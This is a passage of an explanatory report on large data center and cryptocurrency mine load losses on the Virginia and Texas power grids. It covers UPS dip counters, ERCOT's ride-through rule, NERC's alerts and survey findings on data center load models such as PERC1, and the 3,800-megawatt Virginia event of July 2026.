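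Dominion and its customers then began changing their settings. Some sites now count a dip only if it lasts longer than six cycles (100 milliseconds) and takes voltage below 85 percent of normal. These settings would have excluded all six dips of July 2024 and, narrowly, a dip of 5.9 cycles. Dominion also wanted to replace electromechanical relays with digital ones at sites serving data centers. According to *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections* (2026), the utility requires data centers to ride through several reclosing attempts of about 50 to 70 milliseconds each, about as long as the July dips.

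Two more losses in 2025 showed mixed results. On May 3, three dips in about a second cut demand by about 540 megawatts, which returned within 15 to 20 minutes. On June 19, another fault on the line that had failed in February caused about 1,300 megawatts at 20 facilities to move to backup power. Dominion told the Virginia State Corporation Commission that all of it returned within 20 to 90 seconds, which the company credited to the adjusted settings.

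That is a large improvement on a loss lasting hours, but the June fault does not isolate the effect of the new settings. It began as a short circuit across all three phases of the line, while the February fault involved one phase and the ground. The new settings also did not prevent the initial drop, so generators still had to respond to a sudden surplus of 1,300 megawatts. A quick return creates another problem, because demand would have risen by almost 19 megawatts per second if the load came back evenly between 20 and 90 seconds after the fault. NERC had already warned that an uncontrolled return could disturb voltage and the balance between supply and demand, and it advised utilities to agree on ramp rates with large customers.

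One site's response also shows how hard these events are to predict from the depth of a voltage dip alone. In May, the site shed about 20 percent of its load when voltage fell to 72 percent of normal for 67 milliseconds. In June, it shed all of its load when voltage fell only to 75 percent for 75 milliseconds. The slightly longer duration may have made the difference, or the owner may have changed the settings between the two events.

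By September 2025, when NERC issued an alert about large loads, it had analyzed several losses of more than 1,000 megawatts.

### How sensitive the settings should be

Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems for data centers at Amazon Web Services, argues that none of the original settings was wrong for an individual building. In *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a 2026 Power Magazine commentary that gives his personal views, he writes that designers chose the settings when data centers were too small to affect the grid, and that "a transfer to battery costs nothing and a dropped rack costs everything". The industry then copied the same designs from campus to campus. He blames the 2024 loss on a lack of coordination between the data centers' counting schemes and the utility's reclosing, and he wants data centers to retire schemes that keep a campus off the grid for hours.

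Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, places more of the responsibility on the data centers. Speaking after a much larger loss in July 2026, he said that the sites should not have disconnected for a normally cleared fault and called them "too sensitive". Faults are routine on any transmission network, and a customer that disconnects whenever one occurs shifts the burden of its own reliability to everyone else. Bernabeu compared the problem to an earlier one with wind and solar plants whose inverters disconnected during minor disturbances. PJM and its stakeholders approved voluntary ride-through guidelines for those plants in 2019.

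The two positions differ less than they seem to, because Savalia also thinks the grid should not have had to absorb the loss. Data centers cannot avoid drawing somewhat less power during dips as deep as those of July 2024, because at a quarter of normal voltage, equipment would need four times its normal current to draw full power. They have much less reason to stay disconnected for hours after voltage has recovered.

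A data center can stay connected to the grid through a fairly severe voltage dip. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* describes a site of about 200 megawatts in the western United States that did so when voltage at its main switchboard fell to half of normal during a fault. The fault took 0.4 seconds to clear, and the site's current doubled from 1,400 to 2,800 amperes. The dip was shallower than those of July 2024 but about six times as long as the longest of them. It was also deeper and longer than the June 2025 dip during which one Virginia site shed all of its load, so some designs tolerate far more severe dips than others.

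A battery can help a data center return to grid power sooner after deeper dips. Talukdar and colleagues, several of whom work for the data center company Verrus, recreated the July 2024 dips in a real-time simulation connected to control hardware. They replaced the simple count of dips with controls based on how deep each dip is, how long it lasts and how fast voltage recovers. The simulated site drew less power during each dip and returned to its earlier level within 100 milliseconds of the voltage recovering. Verrus is promoting this design, and the trial did not involve a full-size data center, but the results suggest that a data center can protect its servers without a lockout.

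Existing buildings are harder to fix. Savalia says some need only new settings, while others need changes to firmware that suppliers never meant customers to adjust, or design changes that take years. Some cannot ride through such faults at all, and he urges the owners of those buildings to tell grid planners. In return, he wants utilities to publish the reclosing sequences on lines that serve data centers, because engineers can't coordinate a counter with a sequence they don't know.

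## Repeated load losses on the Texas grid

Texas has lost computational load more often than Virginia, but in smaller amounts. In June 2026, ERCOT told the state's utility commission that it had counted 28 events since the start of 2023 in which at least 100 megawatts of large computational load tripped after a voltage or frequency disturbance, according to Utility Dive. The largest loss by July 2025 was 432 megawatts, compared with about 1,500 in Virginia in July 2024. An ERCOT engineer who analyzes these events wrote in a filing, *NOGRR Comments* (Gravois, 2026), that the computing sites involved were all cryptocurrency mines, at least until March 2026. The Texas record is therefore only indirect evidence about AI data centers.

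### Mines, motors and oil fields

Computing accounted for only a small part of the largest recent loss of demand in Texas. On December 7, 2022, a breaker failed to open at a West Texas substation, and a fault across all three phases (the three conductors of a power line) lasted 19 cycles, or about a third of a second. Faults there normally clear in three or four cycles. Gravois (2025), in *ERCOT Large Load Loss/Reduction Events 2020-2024*, puts the loss at about 1,560 megawatts, spread over hundreds of customers. Two dozen oil and gas sites together lost about 420 megawatts, and ten large electronic loads together lost 162 megawatts, about a tenth of the total. Grid frequency rose to 60.235 Hz and took more than 12 minutes to recover.

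Eight of the 13 events that ERCOT identified from 2020 to 2023 came from a single industrial site on the Texas coast. Some industrial sites control motor speed with variable-frequency drives, which can be as sensitive to voltage as a server's power supply. ERCOT's *FAQ* (2025) says that work with one industrial customer had stopped that customer's repeated trips by 2023. But ERCOT's slides in NERC's *Emerging Large Loads Technical Conference* (2026) list two more events, on July 30 and November 1, 2025, at an industrial site with such drives, possibly the same site. An event in June 2025 involved crypto mines as well as oil and gas sites.

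Gravois also searched for losses at large electronic loads from November 2023 onward and found 24 events, all at crypto mines. Four of these events don't show whether the mines could ride through a fault, because the fault put the line that fed them out of service.

In the rest, the size of the loss depended heavily on the type of fault. At a cluster of mines in Central Texas, single-phase faults cut demand by 17 to 40 percent, while two events with three-phase faults each cut it by about two-thirds. One of these, on May 22, 2024, caused the 432-megawatt loss. ERCOT says no larger loss occurred because no three-phase fault had recently struck the 345-kilovolt network where it would affect many sites. That is partly luck, so the size of past losses is a poor guide to the size of the next one.

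### The partial loss of November 18, 2024

A single-phase fault on a 345-kilovolt line in Far West Texas cleared in four cycles, or about 67 milliseconds. Seven large loads that had been drawing a total of 625.5 megawatts dropped by 196.8 megawatts. Gravois identifies the sites only by letter; six were crypto mines, and he gives no type for the seventh, Load N.

| Site | Demand before (MW) | Lowest voltage on the faulted phase (% of normal) | Demand lost (MW) | Share lost |
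|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load K | 194.0 | 8 | 85.5 | 44% |
| Load G | 67.6 | 73 | 67.6 | 100% |
| Load L | 129.7 | 60 | 22.7 | 18% |
| Load E | 114.0 | 65 | 11.6 | 10% |
| Load M | 86.2 | 63 | 6.6 | 8% |
| Load O | 28.2 | 59 | 1.6 | 6% |
| Load N | 5.8 | Not reported | 1.2 | 21% |

The depth of the voltage dip was a poor predictor of how much load a site lost. Load G had the mildest dip of the six measured sites and lost all of its load, while Load O had one of the deepest and lost 6 percent. A planner who assumed that every site trips at the same voltage would have been wrong about most of these sites.

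Recorder data from Load L show how part of a site can trip. The site's demand was balanced across the three phases before the fault and unbalanced afterward, with most of the loss on the faulted phase. If each phase had carried a third of the demand, about 43 megawatts, the site lost the equivalent of about half of one phase's load. Many of its machines evidently kept running because they drew power from a phase whose voltage had barely dipped.

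That can't fully explain the loss at Load K, which lost more than a third of its demand, so some of the loss must have come from the other two phases. Transformers are one possible reason, since a common winding arrangement spreads a voltage dip on one phase across two. For Load G and two similar sites, which had dropped to zero in several earlier events, Gravois suggests, with a question mark, that protection against an imbalance between phases may have shut down the whole facility.

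### NERC's second incident review

In January 2026, NERC published a review of load losses at Texas cryptocurrency mines (NERC, *Incident Review Posted*, 2026). Wharton (2026) summarizes it for PJM in *NERC Lessons Learned / Incident Reviews*. The review covers 26 events in which mines reduced their demand by 17 to 95 percent after normally cleared faults. A voltage drop to about 70 percent of normal was enough to make the mines disconnect within milliseconds.

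Unlike the Virginia data centers, crypto mines typically have no UPS or backup generators. TRC, an engineering consultancy, explains that their controls shut the machines down almost instantly once voltage falls below a threshold. The mines then return in several stages, at speeds that vary from site to site.

NERC advises owners to review relays that trip on excess current in the neutral wire, which carries the imbalance between phases. When many machines on one phase stop, that current rises, and an overly sensitive relay could turn a partial loss into a complete one. NERC also wants planners to account for transformer windings and coordinate the ride-through of cooling equipment. It warns that these improvements probably won't solve the problem for faults on more than one phase, which could cause the largest losses.

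### How much load Texas can lose at once

The same loss of demand moves frequency about five times as far in Texas as in the Eastern Interconnection, and the Texas grid can't export much of the surplus power. ERCOT has about 1,220 megawatts of direct-current connections to other grids, compared with a record demand of 85,508 megawatts. These connections carry a controlled amount of power and don't let Texas share the inertia of neighboring grids.

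In 2025, ERCOT estimated that the grid could withstand a sudden loss of 2,600 megawatts of load. The study used a frequency limit of 60.4 Hz, according to GridMonitor's *09/19/2025 ERCOT LLWG Meeting Summary* (2025), a third-party account of an ERCOT working group. The estimate is roughly consistent with the 2022 event, when a loss of 1,560 megawatts raised frequency by 0.235 Hz. If the rise is proportional to the loss, it would take about 2,650 megawatts to raise frequency by 0.4 Hz, from the normal 60 Hz to the limit.

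ERCOT's engineers based the study on actual grid conditions at 2:47 a.m. on March 12, 2024. Inertia was moderate then, but generators and batteries had unusually little room to reduce what they fed into the grid. Batteries provided 582 megawatts of that room. That room tends to be larger when inertia is lowest, because wind and solar plants then supply much of the power and can cut their output when frequency rises. The engineers also assumed that none of the lost load came back, which is realistic for a Virginia-style lockout but pessimistic for a site that returns within seconds.

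By March 2026, ERCOT had raised the limit to 3,200 megawatts after accounting for how batteries respond to frequency changes. Batteries help because they respond quickly. In later simulations described in *Status Update* (Kang, 2026), the grid held about 201 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy. At that level, losing 3,200 megawatts of load would initially raise frequency by 60 × 3.2 ÷ (2 × 201), or 0.48 Hz per second. If nothing responded, frequency would reach 60.4 Hz in 0.84 seconds. At the 2024 low of 130 gigawatt-seconds, it would take 0.54 seconds.

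Simulated losses already exceed the limit. *Final Ad Hoc Interim Voltage Ride-Through Assessment for Large Loads* (Cheng, 2026) simulated normally cleared three-phase faults at 147 points on the network, with about 20 gigawatts of existing and soon-to-connect large loads. Four groups of sites, two in West Texas and two in North and North Central Texas, could each lose between 5,438 and 5,957 megawatts after a single fault. The groups must overlap, because their approved capacities add up to about 25 gigawatts, more than the study included.

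These figures are based on every site drawing all the power ERCOT has approved for it, but sites usually draw less. ERCOT's *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026), a notice dated June 26, says that each of the four groups was drawing less than 3,200 megawatts at the time. In May 2025, the simultaneous peak of all approved large loads was about half their approved capacity. At that ratio, the worst group would lose a little under 3,000 megawatts, which leaves little room below 3,200 megawatts for sites that are still installing machines.

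In February 2026, about 5.7 gigawatts of large loads were operating on the Texas grid, another 3.1 had approval to start, and 14.1 had completed their planning studies. By the summer, developers had asked ERCOT to study more than 438 gigawatts, about five times the grid's record demand and 137 times the load-loss limit. Most of that will probably never be built. But the 22.9 gigawatts that were operating, approved or fully studied in February are already seven times the limit, and many of the sites are close together.

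ERCOT doesn't expect transmission upgrades to solve this problem. *Status Updates* (Kang, 2025) describes a study of whether they could reduce load losses on a 2030–31 grid with 15.2 gigawatts of electronic load. *PGRR 122 Reliability Performance Criteria for Loss of Load* (Huang, 2026) concludes that such upgrades would not be effective for most of the faults tested, and that paying plants to cut output quickly would not be either.

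ESIG's *Engaging with Large Loads* reports that ERCOT has already lowered the limits on power flow over some groups of transmission lines, to leave room for the extra flow if a mine behind them trips. The lower limits mean cutting generation in the area even during normal operation.

### The ride-through rule

ERCOT proposed ride-through requirements for large computational loads on November 14, 2025, in NOGRR 282, a revision to its operating guide. The Public Utility Commission of Texas approved the revision on July 9, 2026, and it has been in force since August 1. In ERCOT's proposal, the category covered sites of at least 75 megawatts where computing and similar electronics make up at least half of the demand.

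ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) gives the final voltage requirements, which apply where the site receives its power from the grid.

| Voltage (% of normal) | Minimum time the site must ride through |
|---|---|
| Above 120 | None |
| Above 110, up to 120 | 1 second |
| 90 to 110 | Continuous |
| 80 to below 90 | 2 seconds |
| 50 to below 80 | 0.5 seconds |
| 35 to below 50 | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 35 | 0.15 seconds |

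The Virginia dips of July 2024 and the Texas fault of November 2024 were all short enough to fall within these limits. The rule also restricts the counters that caused most of the Virginia loss. A site may not switch to backup power just because it has counted a certain number of dips that it should ride through. If its equipment cannot work without such a counter, the site must tolerate at least six dips in 90 seconds, which would cover the six dips in 82 seconds that occurred in Virginia.

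A site may reduce its demand while riding through a dip below 80 percent of normal voltage, but it must return to 90 percent of its earlier demand within two seconds of voltage recovering above 90 percent. If the site switches its load to an internal backup source during the dip, the limit is half a second. Sites that complete their interconnection requirements after January 1, 2028, will have to keep drawing power when voltage is between 50 and 80 percent of normal, with demand falling no more than in proportion to the voltage, unless they switch to internal backup and meet the half-second limit.

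The two-second limit is partly a concession to industry, but it also has technical support. Kang compared sites returning within one second and within two seconds, including on a grid with lower inertia and on one with 4 gigawatts more computational load. The grid remained stable in every case, and frequency changed more gently with the two-second return. He did not test a longer delay. An earlier comparison also found that frequency was more stable when sites kept drawing power during deeper dips, which supports the 2028 requirement. A loss of 3,200 megawatts could push frequency past 60.4 Hz in less than a second unless other equipment responded, so a site that returned after two seconds would be too late to help.

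Sites must also stay connected indefinitely between 58.8 and 61.2 Hz, and for 299 seconds at up to 63 Hz. ERCOT raised the 63 Hz limit from 61.8 Hz during drafting because the surplus power after one large loss of load could otherwise cause more computing sites to trip.

The rules give a site that fails almost a year to correct the problem, with 90 days to investigate once ERCOT asks, 90 more to write a plan and 180 to carry it out. The site faces no immediate penalty, but ERCOT can order it to disconnect and stay disconnected if ERCOT decides that it poses an imminent risk.

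### Objections from data centers and miners

The Data Center Coalition argued that the rule singled out data centers and crypto mines although they behaved no differently from other large customers. The Texas record gave this objection some support, since it contained no data center trips at the time. But ERCOT replied that data centers could be just as sensitive to three-phase faults, and the losses in Virginia had already shown that data centers can trip on a large scale. ERCOT plans separate rules for other large loads.

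The coalition said that some requirements would not be technically achievable for years. Poursoltan (2026), in *NOGRR Comments*, opposed rapid adoption on the coalition's behalf and asked for a process in which engineers from both sides would work out the details. Gravois answered that two UPS makers, Eaton and Vertiv, had confirmed that their equipment could meet the proposed requirements, and that several developers said they could meet them or come very close.

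Slides from Schneider Electric, another UPS maker, suggest that both sides were partly right. Schneider's traditional UPS waits a second after voltage recovers and then by default takes 10 seconds to return its load to the grid, which is far too slow for the rule. With new firmware, it returns 90 percent of the load within 0.3 seconds. Schneider has an interest in making this claim, but updating firmware on existing equipment is a much smaller obstacle than waiting for a new generation of hardware.

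Whether the rule should cover cooling was harder to settle. The coalition wanted the voltage requirements to cover only the computing equipment or 70 percent of a site's demand, according to Gravois's *NOGRR Comments* (2026) of March 27. ERCOT kept cooling in the rule but let cooling equipment drop out when voltage falls below 35 percent of normal, and equipment that does so doesn't count toward the required recovery. The same final version requires sites to ride through voltages between 20 and 35 percent of normal for 0.15 seconds rather than 0.25.

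The miners' technical objection seems stronger than the data centers', because a mine without a UPS has no battery settings to change. The Texas Blockchain Council said that it knew of no battery system successfully deployed at the necessary scale and put the cost at more than $1.6 million per megawatt, or more than $160 million for a 100-megawatt mine. ERCOT doesn't require batteries, and it lets a mine stop drawing power during a deep dip if the mine recovers in time. It is unclear whether thousands of machines can restart within two seconds, and the staged recoveries in NERC's review suggest that this may be difficult.

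Both groups also disputed ERCOT's authority, as did Texas Industrial Energy Consumers, which represents large industrial users. They argued that companies that trade in the wholesale market agree to follow ERCOT's rules, but retail customers have not. The industrial group wanted to replace "requirements" with "guidance". Bigbee (2026) rejected the challenge on ERCOT's behalf in *NOGRR Comments*, and a lawyer on the commission's staff advised that authority delegated by the commission was sufficient. The commissioners approved the rule unanimously.

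### Sites that came before the rule

Most existing sites are exempt. A site qualifies if it was operating or had written approval to start by November 14, 2025, the day ERCOT filed its proposal. A planned site can qualify if it had signed its connection agreements and provided the necessary funding by then, and had finished its interconnection study. Some sites that did not need that study can qualify if they start drawing power by December 31, 2026. ERCOT's *NOGRR Comments* (2026) of January 30 added a condition that an exempt site loses its status if it expands beyond a certain threshold.

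The date came eight months before the rule was approved. The power company Vistra, the developer Intersect and the Texas Blockchain Council called this retroactive because a company that had committed to a design in early 2026 might then have to change it. Vistra proposed July 10, 2026, and the Data Center Coalition at first wanted January 1, 2027. ERCOT refused to move the date because each extra month would have exempted more sites and could have forced it to curtail customers in real time.

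The exemptions leave much of the present risk in place. Cheng found that none of the sites in the four groups met the new voltage requirements. In June, Huang proposed making 3,200 megawatts a formal planning limit. If a single fault could cause a larger loss of load than that, ERCOT and the transmission companies would look for an upgrade costing less than $200 million. If they found none, they might approve less demand for new sites. The last resort would be an operating limit, under which ERCOT could order sites to use less power before any fault occurs.

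## NERC's September 2025 alert and its findings on data center models

ERCOT's limit of 3,200 megawatts is useful only if planners can estimate how much load a fault would remove, which they do with computer simulations. On September 9, 2025, NERC sent utilities across North America a Level 2 alert about large loads, in part to learn how well those utilities could make this estimate. Load losses like those in Virginia prompted the alert.

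*Large Loads Action Plan* (Dharmawardena, 2026), a set of slides from a NERC engineer, defines the three levels of NERC alerts. A Level 1 alert only provides information. A Level 2 alert recommends specific actions and requires recipients to reply. A Level 3 alert contains actions that NERC considers essential, and NERC's board has to approve it first. NERC issued a Level 3 alert about computational loads in May 2026.

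NERC sent its September alert, *Large Load Interconnection, Study, Commissioning, and Operations* (2025), to eight kinds of organization, including transmission owners, local distribution utilities, grid operators and regional planners. Recipients had to answer NERC's questions by January 28, 2026, but faced no penalty for ignoring its recommendations. NERC did not send the alert to data center owners because it had not yet created a category for registering them. NERC could only encourage utilities to work with them on the answers.

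### What NERC recommended and asked

In its longest recommendation, NERC said that utilities' conditions for connecting a large load should cover how fast demand may rise or fall, how a site must recover after a disturbance, and how much load a single fault may disconnect. NERC also wanted design requirements to keep sites from contributing to oscillations, both the slow ones between regions and the subsynchronous ones that can damage generating units. Load losses had prompted the alert, but it also addressed power swings.

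The alert recommended that planners simulate nearby sites together, since one fault can disconnect several of them, and decide when a site needs a more detailed study, for example where the grid is weak. It recommended that utilities check a site's model against the installed equipment at startup, and again at each stage if the site grows over several years. It also recommended direct communication between control rooms and large customers, and better demand forecasts.

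The alert's 105 questions, grouped by type of recipient, were more pointed than its recommendations. NERC asked planners whether they had large loads whose response to a disturbance was unknown. It asked those responsible for power supplies whether their studies accounted for demand that changes within a minute and for load that drops off and is slow to return.

Utilities also had to list every large load already operating or expected by the end of 2027, and attach the files they used to simulate it. A utility with no size threshold of its own had to include sites of 20 megawatts or more. For the first time, NERC would be able to examine the models itself instead of asking utilities to rate them.

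### The answers

NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) says the public summary of the responses, the *Aggregated Report on NERC Level 2 Alert*, came out in March 2026. RTO Insider's *NERC* (2026), a trade-press article of March 18, reports that most respondents had not met the recommendations. *NERC Large Load Actions* (Lauby, 2026), a presentation by NERC's chief engineer, says they lacked specific procedures for modeling large loads, bringing them into service, operating them, and including them in short- and long-term plans.

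Many respondents also had no process for coordinating the protection settings of large loads with the utilities that connect them. That gap matters because a mismatch between the data centers' dip counters and the utility's reclosing attempts caused most of the July 2024 loss. Many said they were waiting for or working with another organization, usually the regional grid operator. *Large Loads Continue to Reshape Power Grid Planning and Operations*, Felter's summary for NERC's regional body in the Midwest, adds that respondents generally lacked direct contact with the owners of large loads and had few recordings of how those loads behaved during disturbances.

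These results probably make the areas with many data centers look less prepared than they are. NERC sent the alert to every registered organization of the eight kinds, including some that have no data centers and expect none. NERC acknowledged in the public summary that these organizations might not find the recommended work useful. A small utility with no data centers has no reason to write a procedure for connecting one, so its "no" is weak evidence of how prepared Northern Virginia is.

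Expected demand growth is just as hard to determine from the answers. The summary includes respondents' forecasts for the end of 2028 and of 2030, but NERC questioned how certain they were because respondents defined "large load" and even "forecast" differently. One utility might count signed contracts while another counts every inquiry. In Texas, developers' requests total almost twenty times the load that was operating, approved or fully studied.

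*AI boom sparks rare warning of 'significant risks' to grid* (Marshall, 2026) cites a projection by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research organization, that data centers could use 9 to 17 percent of US electricity by the end of the decade.

### Three quarters of the models

Malik writes in Bloomberg that NERC evaluated more than 33 gigawatts of operating US data centers and judged roughly three in four of the models used to simulate them "insufficient to represent data-center dynamic behavior". The article credits "a September report", which would mean September 2025 because the article dates from August 2026.

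The September alert cannot be the source of the finding, because it doesn't assess anyone's models. NERC was only then asking for the files, and it promised the results in "a forthcoming report". The finding almost certainly comes from the March 2026 summary. In Lauby's timeline of NERC's major releases on large loads, the alert is the only entry for September 2025. NERC filed the March summary among the 2025 alerts on its website, which may explain the mistake. Some doubt remains because the accounts of the summary by Lauby, Dharmawardena and Felter don't include the figure.

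As Malik words it, the three quarters is a share of models, while the 33 gigawatts is the size of the data centers they represent, so the two figures don't show that about 25 gigawatts of data centers have poor models. For example, if four sites draw 850, 50, 50 and 50 megawatts and three of the four models are inadequate, those three could cover 15 percent of the demand or 95 percent, depending on whether the biggest site is among them. The share of sites with poor models is also uncertain, since a utility may use several models for one campus.

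The finding also does not mean that the remaining quarter are accurate. A model file shows what behavior the model can represent and which settings the planner chose. Checking whether the real site behaves that way requires comparing the model with a recording of a disturbance, and respondents had few such recordings.

### How a steady-load model misses a disconnection

A dynamic load model describes how a load behaves over milliseconds to minutes during a disturbance. The simplest alternative is a static model, in which demand depends only on the voltage at that moment:

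$$P = P_0\left[a\left(\frac{V}{V_0}\right)^2 + b\,\frac{V}{V_0} + c\right], \qquad a+b+c=1$$

Here P₀ is the demand at the normal voltage V₀. The share a behaves like an electric heater, whose power falls with the square of the voltage. The share b draws constant current, and the share c draws constant power. If voltage drops to 30 percent of normal, the three kinds of load draw 9, 30 and 100 percent of their usual power.

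Whatever shares the planner chooses, demand returns to P₀ as soon as voltage returns to V₀. The formula depends only on the present voltage, so it cannot represent a site that has switched to batteries and stayed on them. In a simulation of the first dip of July 2024 using this formula, demand would fall for 42 milliseconds and then return in full.

NERC's *Data Center Load Modeling Technical Reference* (2026), a draft guide for planners, lists both these static models and models based on electric motors among the traditional models whose limits have become evident. Motor models can lead planners to prepare for the wrong problem. After a fault, motors that have slowed down draw extra current and hold the voltage low, so a planner may decide to add equipment that raises it. In Virginia, the voltage instead rose too high, and operators had to disconnect that kind of equipment.

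Planners can also use the more elaborate composite load model, which combines several kinds of motor with electronic and static loads. It can simulate part of the electronic load disconnecting when voltage falls, but Dharmawardena (2025) says it cannot represent all of a data center's characteristics. Some planners had instead used a model of electric-vehicle chargers. *PERC1 Data Center Modeling* (Kosterev, 2026) calls the data center model currently used for the western grid "no longer adequate".

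### How PERC1 represents ceasing and reconnecting

The charger model was a good starting point because a vehicle charger and a server's power supply both convert alternating current to direct current through electronics, and both may stop drawing power when voltage falls too low. According to *PERC1 Load Model* (Weber, 2026), EPRI introduced its charger model in 2022, and PERC1 (Power Electronic Reconnecting and Ceasing) followed in 2025.

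PERC1 adds the missing memory by tracking what fraction of the load is connected. According to *A Hybrid Systems Approach to Parameterizing the PERC1 Model for Data Centers* (2026), the model reduces the connected fraction if voltage stays below a threshold for a set time, then ramps the load back up once voltage recovers. The model also limits the current the load can draw and includes filters that shape how the load responds to changes.

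The table applies a simplified version of this logic to 1,500 megawatts of data centers during a 42-millisecond dip to 30 percent of normal voltage. In both models, the load draws constant current while connected. In the PERC1-style model, the load stops drawing grid power once voltage has been below 70 percent of normal for 20 milliseconds. It then waits one second after voltage recovers and returns at a steady rate over ten seconds, as Schneider Electric's traditional UPS does by default.

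| Moment | Static model (MW) | PERC1-style model (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 10 milliseconds into the dip | 450 | 450 |
| 30 milliseconds into the dip | 450 | 0 |
| Half a second after voltage recovers | 1,500 | 0 |
| 6 seconds after voltage recovers | 1,500 | 750 |
| 12 seconds after voltage recovers | 1,500 | 1,500 |

A planner using the static model would conclude that the grid had no further problem once the fault cleared. In the other model, generation exceeds demand by 1,500 megawatts for a full second, then by a smaller amount for another ten seconds. The table leaves out the rise in voltage and frequency that the missing demand would also cause in a complete simulation.

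To reproduce the July 2024 loss, a planner has to simulate more than one voltage dip, along with the utility's reclosing attempts and the data centers' dip counters. In *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), the Level 3 alert, NERC sets PERC1 or a model at least as capable as the minimum, and asks planners to model protection that could switch a site to backup power and back.

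EPRI (2026) says PERC1 lacks "multi-point" ride-through, meaning different time limits at different voltages. The model therefore can't fully represent the new Texas rule, which requires a site to stay connected for 0.5 seconds at 60 percent of normal voltage but only 0.25 seconds at 40 percent. If a planner sets a single limit of 0.5 seconds, the simulated site will stay connected too long in the deeper dip; with 0.25 seconds, it will disconnect too early in the shallower one. EPRI is developing a successor, PERC2, to fix this and recommends PERC1 in the meantime for both computing and cooling loads.

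Modelers also choose how finely to divide a site. *PERC1 Model Development* (Sundaresh, 2026), another EPRI presentation, describes two ways to model a 100-megawatt data center with 50 megawatts behind UPS units, 30 in variable-speed drives, 10 in ordinary motors and 10 in lighting. The first uses PERC1 for the UPS units and drives and older models for the rest. The second treats all 100 megawatts as a single PERC1 load, which is easier to set up but can't show the computers staying on the grid while some of the cooling drops out.

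PERC1 also mainly models how a load responds to the grid. It won't reproduce the power swings of a training job unless the planner supplies them separately. Modeling fast instabilities in power supplies, like the 23 Hz oscillation in Texas, generally requires electromagnetic transient (EMT) models, which calculate the electrical wave in very small time steps. A report from the National Laboratory of the Rockies describes the trade-off between accuracy and practicality and suggests hybrid approaches.

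### An inadequate model is not a dangerous site

The constant-power model, though crude, would have predicted the response of the western data center that stayed connected at half its normal voltage. The site's current doubled, as the formula above gives for a load that draws constant power. But the model cannot show a disconnection, so for a Virginia site that switched to backup power, it would have wrongly shown the entire load still on the grid.

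NERC's finding therefore shows how little planners know, and it can't be converted into megawatts at risk. Some of the sites with inadequate models would ride through a fault and others would not, but planners can't tell which from the models. This is still a serious problem because, without knowing how much load a fault could remove, planners can't determine whether the grid would withstand it or how much more load they can safely connect nearby.

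Better models could worsen the outlook by revealing groups of data centers that would all disconnect from the grid at once, or improve it by showing that a utility has been holding back connections unnecessarily.

### Why good data are hard to get

Planners can download PERC1, but its settings have to come from the data center, and *A Hybrid Systems Approach to Parameterizing the PERC1 Model for Data Centers* says planners generally don't know them. According to NERC's draft guide, a data center's response depends on firmware, internal protection and proprietary power management. Manufacturers and operators have commercial reasons to keep these details private. Marshall reports that companies running AI data centers typically don't have to share data on sharp power swings either.

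Sometimes no single company has all the information. In a wholesale data center, the landlord provides the building, power and cooling, while the tenants own the servers. The landlord, the tenants or both may own the UPS units. The utility may deal only with the landlord, who may not know how a tenant has set its equipment.

NERC keeps individual survey answers confidential and publishes only combined results, so the public can't see whether the poor models are concentrated in Virginia, in Texas or in places with hardly any data centers.

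An accurate data center model can go out of date. Virginia data centers changed their UPS settings after the February 2025 loss, so a model that matched them that month could have been wrong by June. Operators also add buildings and replace servers, and a cryptocurrency mine may become an AI training site. NERC's Level 3 alert gives that conversion as an example of a change that should prompt a new study.

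Engineers can try to estimate the settings from grid recordings, but the recordings often narrow a setting only to a range. If a site stays connected through a dip to 75 percent of normal voltage but disconnects during an equally long dip to 60 percent, its threshold could be anywhere in between. A model could therefore match both recordings and still wrongly predict whether the site stays connected during a dip to 68 percent. *A Hybrid Systems Approach to Parameterizing the PERC1 Model for Data Centers* proposes a method for estimating the settings from such recordings and tests it on synthetic ones.

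More detailed models also need measurements. Lu, Xiao and Weng write in *Dynamic Load Model for Data Centers with Pattern-Consistent Calibration* (2026) that models built from the physics of the equipment are typically not calibrated to the operation of real facilities. A library of EMT models from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has not yet been validated against measured data, according to *EMT Modeling and Coordinated Mode-Transition Ride-Through Control of Modern Data Centers* (2026).

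Poor models also make it hard to verify reported improvements. In May 2026, Aaron Tinjum of the Data Center Coalition told Marshall that better communication between NERC, utilities and operators had greatly reduced load transfers in Virginia and in some instances perhaps eliminated them. Without a reliable model, a planner can test such a claim only by waiting for the next serious fault. In Northern Virginia, that fault came on July 22.

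## The loss of 3,800 megawatts in Virginia on July 22, 2026

At 7:56 that morning, a 230-kilovolt line failed in Northern Virginia, and about 3,800 megawatts of data center load moved to backup power within roughly a minute and a half. It was the largest load transfer PJM had experienced, about two and a half times as large as those of July 2024 and February 2025.

The incident began with broken hardware on a transmission line, so steadier power demand from AI training would not have prevented it. PJM and Dominion presented preliminary findings on August 6 but did not report in them how much of the lost load was used for AI.

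### Six dips and two losses

Each phase of the line runs on two parallel wires. One of these wires pulled out of the metal sleeve that anchored it to a tower, and a short circuit formed between two phases just outside the Roundtable substation. The short circuit drew 28,800 amperes, and relays cleared it in two to three cycles of the grid's current, or 33 to 50 milliseconds. Three automatic attempts to return the line to service then failed because the damage was permanent.

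The table combines the times in Dominion's slides, which Wharton published together with PJM's, with the equivalent steps of July 2024.

| Time | Event | Seconds after the fault | Same step in July 2024 (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 07:56:09 | Fault, followed at once by the first failed reclosing | 0 | 0 and 0.5 |
| 07:56:10 | Three capacitor banks apparently disconnect | 1 | – |
| 07:56:25 | Second reclosing fails at the Roundtable end | 16 | 15.9 |
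| 07:56:30 | Second reclosing fails at the Enterprise end | 21 | 21.3 |
| 07:56:33 | First load loss, 2,970 MW | 24 | 15.9 (about 1,260 MW) |
| 07:57:25 | Third reclosing fails at the Roundtable end | 76 | 76.2 |
| 07:57:30 | Third reclosing fails at the Enterprise end | 81 | 81.7 |
| 07:57:40 | Second load loss, 1,099 MW; another capacitor bank disconnects | 91 | – |
| 07:57:54 to 07:58:14 | Two more capacitor banks disconnect | 105 to 125 | – |
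| 07:59:05 to 07:59:55 | Two reactors connect | 176 to 226 | – |

Dominion reports that all the protection on the line worked as designed. It also notes that one data center fed current back into the fault on three attempts, but the slides don't explain how.

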